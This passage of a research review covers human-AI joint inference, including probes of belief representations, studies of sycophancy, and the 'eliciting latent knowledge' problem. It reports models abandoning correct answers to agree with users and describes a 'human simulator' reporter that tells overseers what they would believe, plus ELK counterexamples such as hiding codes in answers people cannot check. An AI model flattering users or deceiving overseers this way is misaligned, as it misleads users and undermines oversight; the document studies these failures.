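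It is hard to know what the person has already taken into account. A hospital system could leave out test results that the doctor has mentioned in the notes, but the doctor may have noticed something without writing it down, or opened a result without reading it. Wrongly leaving out a clue can be worse than repeating it, because the person may never use it.

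## Keeping the machine's conclusion apart from the user's in language models

In most of the systems described so far, the person model and the machine's own inference are separate components that designers can inspect individually. A language model has no such division. It learns to continue text, and text records what people say as well as what is true. The same model can complete a quiz with the correct answer and a conversation between two mistaken friends with the wrong one. Its answer to a question could therefore be its own conclusion or a prediction of what somebody would say. The two are hardest to tell apart when the user has already given an opinion. If a doctor writes "I think this is pneumonia" and the model agrees, it could have reached that diagnosis independently or could be repeating the doctor's view.

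### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers have looked inside language models for separate records of what someone believes and what is true. Their basic tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is a list of activations, w and b are fitted to labelled examples, and σ converts the total into a probability.

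In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories of a kind that Bayesian theory of mind handles with explicit models. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. Noor still believes the statement "The jug contains oat milk", but it is now false. The researchers trained probes on each attention head, a component that moves information between words. For many heads, the probes could predict whether a statement was true in the story. For most, they could not predict whether the character believed it, but for a group in the middle layers they did so with over 80 per cent accuracy.

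A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also pushed the activations in the direction the probes associated with "true for the character, false in fact". Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while a push in a random direction had no effect. Accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent.

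Probes can also pick up features that merely accompany a belief. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, balanced their examples for topic, length and several other features, and still warn that subtle differences probably remain. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of other people's beliefs change with a prompt's wording even when it shouldn't matter, while representations of the facts are fairly stable.

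Newer studies rely more on intervention. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked about a character's belief looks back to earlier parts of the story to retrieve the relevant state of the object. If the text says that one character can see another, the model uses this to update its representation of what the first character believes.

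Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied a small part of the model's internal state from one example to another and checked whether the answer changed. One part held a colour, but altering it changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. A different part, active where the question is asked, selected which of the two colours to report. Detecting "blue" with a probe in such a model therefore doesn't show whether blue is what Anna believes or the cup's real colour. They also caution that a part that can change an answer may not be the mechanism the model normally uses. They compared their results with random interventions and checked that removing the selecting part disrupted ordinary answers.

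The mechanisms that language models use to track beliefs may not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes attention heads that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Much the same heads respond to an out-of-date photograph, or to a copied list in a computer program that keeps its old values when the original changes. Adding the signal from the photograph examples to stories about beliefs shifted the answers as strongly as adding the signal from the belief stories themselves.

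In all these stories, the "truth" is whatever the narrator states. The problem is different when a user contradicts something the model learned in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tracked which answer two models favoured at each layer. The correct answer pulled ahead in the later layers when the user gave no opinion, but never gained a strong lead when the user gave a wrong one. This suggests that a wrong opinion can stop the model from reaching the right answer, leaving no finished conclusion for a probe to recover. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) instead suggests that models actively suppress correct knowledge. It reports detecting, with 74 to 85 per cent accuracy, the sentences in a model's reasoning that commit it to a user's wrong suggestion, but such sentences could be detectable under either explanation.

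### How much weight a user's claim deserves

Sycophancy is a fault in joint inference because the model gives the user's opinion more weight than it deserves. The opinion often does deserve some weight. In the scan example, a reader's answer of "disease" should raise the probability of disease from 0.30 to 0.77, but should leave it at 0.30 if the reader is guessing. Repeating an opinion more firmly without a new reason adds little evidence, so a model that gives in on the third repetition is counting one opinion three times.

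A model can agree with a user without being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who says that 18 − 12 = 6 and a model that concurs, which it labels genuine agreement. To find cases where the model abandons its own answer, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first records the model's answer to a question, then asks again with the user suggesting a different one. Designers can likewise ask for the machine's conclusion before the user gives an opinion, although the wording of the question may already reveal that opinion.

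*BrokenMath* (2025) tried another check on models that attempt to prove false theorems for a user. When the small model Qwen3-4B was asked to prove the opposite, true statement, it attempted to do so in 97.7 per cent of cases. The model therefore probably did not firmly believe the false theorem, but a model with no view either way would behave the same.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, developed a measure for questions without a known answer, such as whether an action is moral or how a negotiation will end. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome X given some evidence E under three conditions:

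1. The prompt contains no opinion.
2. A named third party believes that X will happen.
3. The user believes that X will happen ("I believe...").

The change in log odds from the first condition to the second measures how the model responds to an opinion in general, and the change from the second to the third measures the extra effect of the opinion being the user's. If a model gives a probability of 0.60 when a third party holds the opinion and 0.75 when the user does, the user effect is ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.69.

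| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An effect of 1.16 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.76, while an effect of 0.07 raises it only to 0.52. The user effect was statistically significant for every model in the table.

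A second measure tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose it gives X a prior probability of 0.40, and gives the evidence a probability of 0.60 if X is true and 0.30 if X is false. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the evidence it should give X a probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 0.57. If the user's opinion moves its answer from 0.57 to 0.75, the error grows by 0.18. But if the model had underreacted to the evidence and answered 0.45, an opinion that moved it to 0.55 would reduce the error, even though the model was responding to the user and not to the evidence. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns. The models were also inconsistent without any opinion in the prompt, with typical errors of 0.20 to 0.45.

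Neither measure establishes how much weight the user's opinion deserved. The Bayesian figure of 0.57 leaves that opinion out, and the comparison with a third party assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger, though a doctor who has examined the patient usually does. Finding the right weight requires a record of how often the user is right, such as a confusion matrix.

The measure can also make a remedy look better than it is. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers, and the user effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But this was partly because the model had begun to defer to third parties as well. The effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the total shift fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

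### Updating or approval-seeking

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is part of the general process by which models revise answers based on what they read. They took questions that four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. The models followed the source more often when its stated track record was better. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with the source.

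If a model defers to please the user, it should defer less when the user won't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see their answers, and the user's claim had about the same effect as before.

This account implies that suppressing sycophancy may also suppress useful corrections. In a further test, half of the suggested answers were right and corrected a mistake by the model. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of suggestions when they came from a user and 27 per cent when they came from a reliable source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much less responsive to a reliable source. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect, making models less responsive to reliable sources as well as to users.

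The researchers then set 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, to zero in each of two smaller models, using only examples of sycophancy to choose them. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so some of the mechanism may still be specific to users.

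The rival explanation is that models learn to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that people, and the models trained on their preferences, rate answers higher when they affirm the user, so training on those ratings rewards agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) provides experimental evidence. When users stated false beliefs, models trained to sound warmer had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models.

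Wang and colleagues' results also partly fit this view. The seven models they tested agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average. "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe", while a user's claim to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate by at most 4.4 points. A model that weighed claims as evidence should have given the professor more weight. But two of the seven, OPT and Pythia, are plain text predictors with no training on human ratings, and every model agreed at least 46.6 per cent of the time, so approval training can't be the only cause.

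The two explanations are compatible. Training for approval may lead a model to give a user's claim too much weight, while the model still updates on the claim in its ordinary way. The private-grader test is evidence against models adjusting each answer to their audience, but it provides little evidence about how training set the weight. Whatever the cause, a test of sycophancy should also measure how often the model accepts a justified correction, since otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

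Different models may also need different remedies. Baez and colleagues trained probes to detect two kinds of sycophancy, giving in on facts and on matters of opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on either kind detected the other well, with an AUC of at least 0.87. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding AUCs were only 0.70 and 0.61.

### Assumptions about what the user wants

A language model also needs some estimate of what the user wants from a reply. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied this in social sycophancy, where models give people excessive reassurance about their own conduct. When they asked models to describe the likely user behind such questions, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". Their method then had three steps:

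1. Ask a model to score nine assumptions from 0 to 1, such as that the user wants emotional support or is in the right.
2. Train probes to predict these scores from the activations of a Llama model.
3. Strengthen or weaken the direction that a probe has found while the Llama model writes its reply.

Weakening the assumption that users wanted validation or emotional support made replies less sycophantic. Reply quality, as scored by another model, fell by at most about 10 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent when the researchers steered directly against sycophancy. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies more evasive, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The method had little effect on factual sycophancy. Steering doesn't prove that the model stores these particular assumptions, because a probe may have found a related feature of the language.

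The models' assumptions may come from conversations between people. Cheng and colleagues showed participants statements that hinted at a wish for reassurance. Participants expected the main response to be emotional support or reassurance in 94 per cent of cases when the statement was addressed to a person, but in only 58 per cent when it was addressed to an AI. The models' assumptions were closer to the 94 per cent figure. A model of a person learned in one setting can be wrong in another, even when the person's words are identical.

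### What sycophantic advice does to decisions

Sycophantic advice can bring the choices of people who lean in opposite directions closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that the choices would move further apart.

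This is probably because the AI still supplied useful information. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when it gave more opposing arguments and objective facts. People may also expect some flattery and allow for it. Choices converged less with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, but they were still no further apart than without an AI.

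In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot seriously hindered people in a different task. Their 557 participants had to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Each participant gave an AI their guess, and it supplied more examples. With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples that obeyed it. The chatbot also made people more confident.

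Even a perfect Bayesian can be misled in this way. Suppose someone gives equal probability to "even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two", and suggests the second to the chatbot, which offers 8-10-12. If the person treats this as a random example, and thinks such an example is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, that rule's probability rises to 0.91. A second such example raises it to 0.99. But the chatbot chose the examples to fit the guess, so they would have looked the same under either rule. As with selective displays, the conclusion can be wrong even if every item is true. The participants depended on the AI for all their new evidence, while in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the AI also raised facts and objections that people had missed.

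### The human simulator

Researchers can detect factual sycophancy because they know the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), considers cases where nobody knows it. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI contains a predictor, which forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera records a false image. To predict that image correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

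The obvious solution is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People can supply the training answers for simple cases where they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer instead. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would respond as follows:

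| Case | Video shows | Diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no theft | Diamond | Safe | Yes | Yes |
| Training: obvious theft | Empty stand | Stolen | No | No |
| Later: hidden tampering | Diamond | Stolen | No | Yes |

The human simulator predicts a person's conclusions very well, but it reports them where the machine's own conclusions should be. Mistakes in the training answers would favour it. If people misjudge 5 of 1,000 videos, the simulator can match all 1,000 answers, while the direct translator matches only 995. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates, a system that predicts what the questioner will believe can answer yes.

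More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on having more sensors than a capable system can deceive. They look for a training method that works in the worst case, so a single plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a competition that drew 197 proposals. It gives these counterexamples to some of the main ideas:

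| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state, because the simulator always gives the same answer to the same video | The reporter uses that state to choose at random among events that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | The reporter hides a code in its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Penalise big changes in the answer after small changes in the predictor's state | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
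| Penalise the use of many parts of the predictor | Predicting a person's belief sometimes takes fewer parts than finding the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state so that the reporter can't reconstruct the video | The best compression itself works by simulating a person |

Some of these failures may be unlikely in practice. The Center was unsure whether the last one is computationally feasible. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out ordinary training producing a human simulator.

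In its follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Center tries to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to. The Center also described a later paper, on when to presume that quantities are independent, as presenting an open problem central to its approach. Neither line of research amounts to a solution. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, or at least a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

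Probes have the same weakness as the reporter. If people label the training statements as true or false, a probe may learn to detect either what is true or what people would call true, and the two match wherever the labels are right. Researchers can test which one it learned by withholding information from the labellers and checking whether the probe follows the hidden facts or the labellers' mistakes. A probe that passes this test could still be wrong in cases that no one can check.

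## Testing whether person and machine together did better

To test for complementarity, a trial must score the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases.

Researchers can assign people at random to work alone or with the machine, or have each person do both on different cases in a random order. The order matters because using a machine affects how people work alone afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. If researchers measure people alone straight after a session with the machine, the solo scores will be too low and the joint system will look better than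 it is.

The cases should also include whatever the person would normally know. In a trial on archived scans, the reader never meets the patient, so the trial can't measure the value of what the reader would have learned by meeting them.

Choosing the better of the person and the machine after seeing the results sets the standard slightly too high. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated. In tests of 100 cases, the higher of their two scores will average about 82 per cent by luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by using earlier cases to identify which is better.

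A trial needs many cases as well as many people. Vaccaro and colleagues found that some experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, while others used 500. If a machine is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 10 percentage points with 15 images and 2 with 500, however many people take part. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, re-examined an experiment in which 1,621 people classified reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with a machine's advice had outperformed both people alone and the machine alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, this result held for two sets of reviews but not for the logic questions.

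### How trials mislead

Most experiments on generative AI compare people working with AI only with people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 such comparisons, but in only 171 cases could they compare the joint result with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, because the other experiments did not report how the AI did by itself.

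Even when researchers measure the machine alone, their method can decide whether the pairing appears to do better. In the analysis of ChatBench described earlier, GPT-4o alone scored 88.4 per cent and Llama-3.1-8b 78.7 per cent, and neither pairing clearly achieved complementarity. Riedl and Weidmann used the same data set but reported scores of 71 and 39 per cent for the two models and 55.5 per cent for people alone. By their figures, people working with either model beat both people alone and that model alone. The analyses covered different groups of workers, but gaps this large probably also reflect how researchers obtained the machine's answers. A language model often does better if it can reason before choosing an option. The fairest baseline is the best result that an organisation could get from the machine alone.

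Tuning a system on the same people and cases used to test it also inflates its score. Suppose designers try 20 unrelated rules for combining answers, each of which is right 80 per cent of the time in the long run. On 200 cases, the highest score will be about 85 per cent on average. Designers should therefore choose the rule before the trial, and test it on new people if it is meant for people it was not tuned on.

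Choosing cases where the machine is weak can reverse the conclusion. In this example, half the cases in the trial are hard, compared with one in ten in practice:

| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Trial | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machine alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| Together | 90% | 80% | 85% | 89% |

The joint system wins the trial, but in practice the organisation would do better with the machine alone.

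Accuracy also doesn't account for time and cost. If a wrong answer costs £1,000 and a reading costs £50, as in the earlier example, a joint system that beats the machine by 1 percentage point saves an average of £10 per case in errors. That wouldn't cover the cost of reading every case, but it would cover reading one in ten if the gain stayed the same. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that people may be worth including even when the machine is more accurate, if they catch rare but very serious errors.

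### The 2024 meta-analysis

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. Their search returned 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They measured effect size as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

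| Joint system compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better party, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better party, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better party, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better party, when the person was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better party, when the machine was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

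People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the gain in those tasks may be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether the person or the machine was stronger made the biggest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform a machine are also better at judging when to trust it. A simpler possible explanation is that people who give the machine's advice too little weight score close to what they would have scored alone, which may be enough to beat a weaker machine but not a stronger one.

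The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any one system, because about 98 per cent of the variation in effect sizes came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the 2026 update found a similar pattern for generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In 54 experiments that compared the pair with whichever of the two did better alone, the pair did worse on average (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outliers changed this average to −0.20. Joint systems did better where the person and the AI handled separate parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues ran many such comparisons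 without correcting for their number, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

In a September 2026 reanalysis led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 conclusion was too pessimistic. They went back to the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants could learn when to rely on the machine. In the typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave outcome feedback, telling people the correct answer after they decided. Those studies supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

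The researchers then fitted many statistical models, some of which allowed for publication bias, and averaged them, giving more weight to those that explained the data better. The table shows g for person and machine together compared with the better of the two alone, with 95 per cent intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
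| Experiments with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The evidence that feedback matters was weak across all experiments, with a Bayes factor of 2.4, but strong among those with explanations, with a Bayes factor of 21. A Bayes factor is the amount by which the data multiply the odds of an effect. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that an explanation can make wrong advice sound convincing, and feedback lets people find out when to believe the advice.

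The evidence for a positive effect is weak. The 0.30 figure comes from 24 effect sizes, and the Berger and colleagues supplement lists only four studies that gave both feedback and explanations. One of these is the experiment with reviews and logic questions, where the advantage on the logic questions did not generalise. The intervals for both estimates with feedback include zero. No study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so some other feature of these experiments may explain the difference. However, the direction of the difference stayed the same when the researchers allowed for each of 12 other features in turn. The reanalysis is stronger evidence that people lose less when they can learn than that they then beat the better party.

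Most studies reported one average for the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with later improvement and so may underestimate learning. In three studies with case-by-case records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better machine when they had informative signals, but not otherwise. A trial should therefore run long enough for people to learn, and should report the later cases separately. Feedback has to be accurate and prompt to be useful, which is hard to arrange in breast screening.

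idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the press release about the reanalysis, adds that it is unclear how far the findings apply to language models. The *AutoAnalysis* paper came out eleven days later, but it neither mentions the reanalysis nor compares experiments by feedback, so it isn't a reply. Its negative average for generative AI would be compatible with Berger and colleagues' argument if most of the newer experiments also gave no feedback.

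### When a person model goes stale

If people learn from a machine's advice, a model of how they judge that was fitted before deployment will gradually become wrong. People may improve by copying the cues the machine uses, or get worse because they look less carefully. They may also change how often they follow the advice.

Suppose the reader's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after a year with the machine, while specificity stays at 0.90. When the machine gives disease a probability of 0.30 and the reader answers "clear", the joint probability of disease is 0.09 if calculated from the old confusion matrix. The correct figure is 0.125, so the system underestimates the risk for patients it may send home.

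Detecting this change requires answers that the machine hasn't influenced. Designers can withhold advice on a small random share of cases, or collect the reader's answer before showing any advice. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they need unaided answers on about 110 diseased scans. If 5 per cent of scans show disease, they need about 2,200 unaided readings in total.

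Disagreement between the person and the machine can give a faster warning because designers can count it without knowing the truth. Campagner and colleagues recommend tracking both disagreement and how often each party corrects the other. In the hospital system described earlier, the share of AI-reported blood clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30 to 12 per cent. With the same error rates as before, designers could detect a fall of that size from about 33 reported clots. The fall would not show whether the radiologists, the patients or the machine had changed. Designers can also compare the person model's log loss on recent answers with its loss when they first validated it.

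There is no standard interval for refitting. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that researchers understand little about how complementarity holds up when people learn or the machine changes. But designers can estimate how much of the past record to use. Suppose the reader's sensitivity falls by 1 percentage point a month, and the record gains 25 unaided answers on diseased scans each month. Using only recent answers makes the estimate noisy, while using old ones makes it out of date:

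| Record used | Standard error | Error from old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last month | 8.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Last 5 months | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Last 24 months | 1.6 points | 12 points |

Five months gives the smallest total error here. The designers could refit every month on the latest five months, or on a shorter period if the reader is changing faster. They should also refit after any change to the machine, its display or the kinds of cases it handles, because the old answers may be responses to a different system.

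### Tracing a gain to its source

A trial that records the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer can show where a gain came from. In one of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays and made 288 judgements:

| What the orthopaedist did | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own answer against the AI's | 45 | 9 |
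| Switched to the AI's answer | 38 | 5 |
| Abandoned an answer that both had given | 10 | 16 |

The orthopaedists and the AI together were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the orthopaedists alone and 78 per cent for the AI alone. Compared with the AI alone, the orthopaedists gained 36 correct answers by keeping their own when the AI disagreed (45 − 9) and lost 6 by abandoning answers they had shared with it (16 − 10), a net gain of 30. Compared with their own first answers, they gained 33 by switching to the AI's (38 − 5) and lost the same 6, a net gain of 27. The study used only 12 X-rays, so the advantage may not extend to other X-rays.

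Three of the seven studies showed complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. But clinicians in those four studies kept their own answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements, so they were hardly reluctant to overrule the AI. The problem may instead be that a more accurate machine makes fewer errors to correct, so people who keep overruling it at the same rate will be wrong more often. Separating the two explanations would require giving similar clinicians machines of different accuracy.

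### Is complementarity the right standard?

Gonzalez and colleagues treat complementarity as the purpose of a team, but Ferrario and colleagues argue that it is better understood as evidence that a process is reliable. The process consists of the person, the machine and the procedure that connects them, used repeatedly for one task.

Their case rests partly on examples showing that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a person is right 55 per cent of the time, a machine 58 and the two together 62, they have achieved complementarity but are still wrong in 38 per cent of cases. If a machine is always right, a person who always follows it is part of a perfectly reliable process, but there is no complementarity because no team can beat the machine.

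A gain of 0.1 points also meets the standard just as a gain of 10 does, and an overall gain can hide losses for particular groups of patients. Doctors can't use the standard to decide whether to trust the joint answer for today's patient, because measuring it requires knowing the correct answer. Ferrario and colleagues would judge a process by its past complementarity and by other evidence, such as whether the recorded outcome measures the right thing, whether users have suitable training and whether anyone monitors errors after deployment.

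The two positions partly answer different questions. A hospital deciding whether to pay readers to work beside a machine needs to know whether they improve on the machine alone, while a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis only needs to know how often the whole process is right. Ferrario and colleagues' approach suits the patient's question better, but it gives no general rule for weighing the different kinds of evidence. A hospital could satisfy most of their indicators and still employ readers who make the results worse, so it also needs to compare the joint results with those of the person or machine alone, whichever is better.

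### Whether people still add anything

Joint systems have done worst when the machine is the better party, which happens more often as machines improve. Amin and colleagues' model suggests the same pattern, at least for people who never learn to allow for overlap. But people can still be the stronger party in demanding work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, tested groups that checked whether published social science results were reproducible. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, so human direction helped, but the assisted teams did no better than people without AI.

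Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answers in advance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals as a team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, professionals had led by about 20 points.

When two teams tie, averaging their forecasts can still reduce the error. If two forecasts have equal error variance and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the variance by (1 + ρ)/2. The average has 10 per cent less error variance than either forecast when ρ is 0.8, but only 2.5 per cent less when ρ is 0.95. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, so the gain may be small.

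If the bots keep improving, the same average could become less accurate than the bots alone. Suppose their error variance falls to half that of the professionals while the correlation stays at 0.8. A simple average would then have 66 per cent of the professionals' error variance, compared with 50 per cent for the bots alone. At this correlation, giving the professionals any positive weight, however small, would make the result worse than using the bots alone. The professionals could still improve the forecast if they had information that the bots lacked, since this would lower the correlation.

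The closest test of combined predictions is Yáñez and colleagues' experiment on neuroscience results. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior says it shows that combining human and machine predictions can help "even in tasks where AI is already superior". But the machine's lead was small by design, and participants predicted the results of finished studies, not future events.

A direct test would be to record the professionals' and bots' forecasts separately before the events, learn the weights for combining them from one season's questions, and apply those weights to the next season's. Comparing the combined forecasts with those of an equally large team of bots alone would show whether the professionals added anything that more bots could not.
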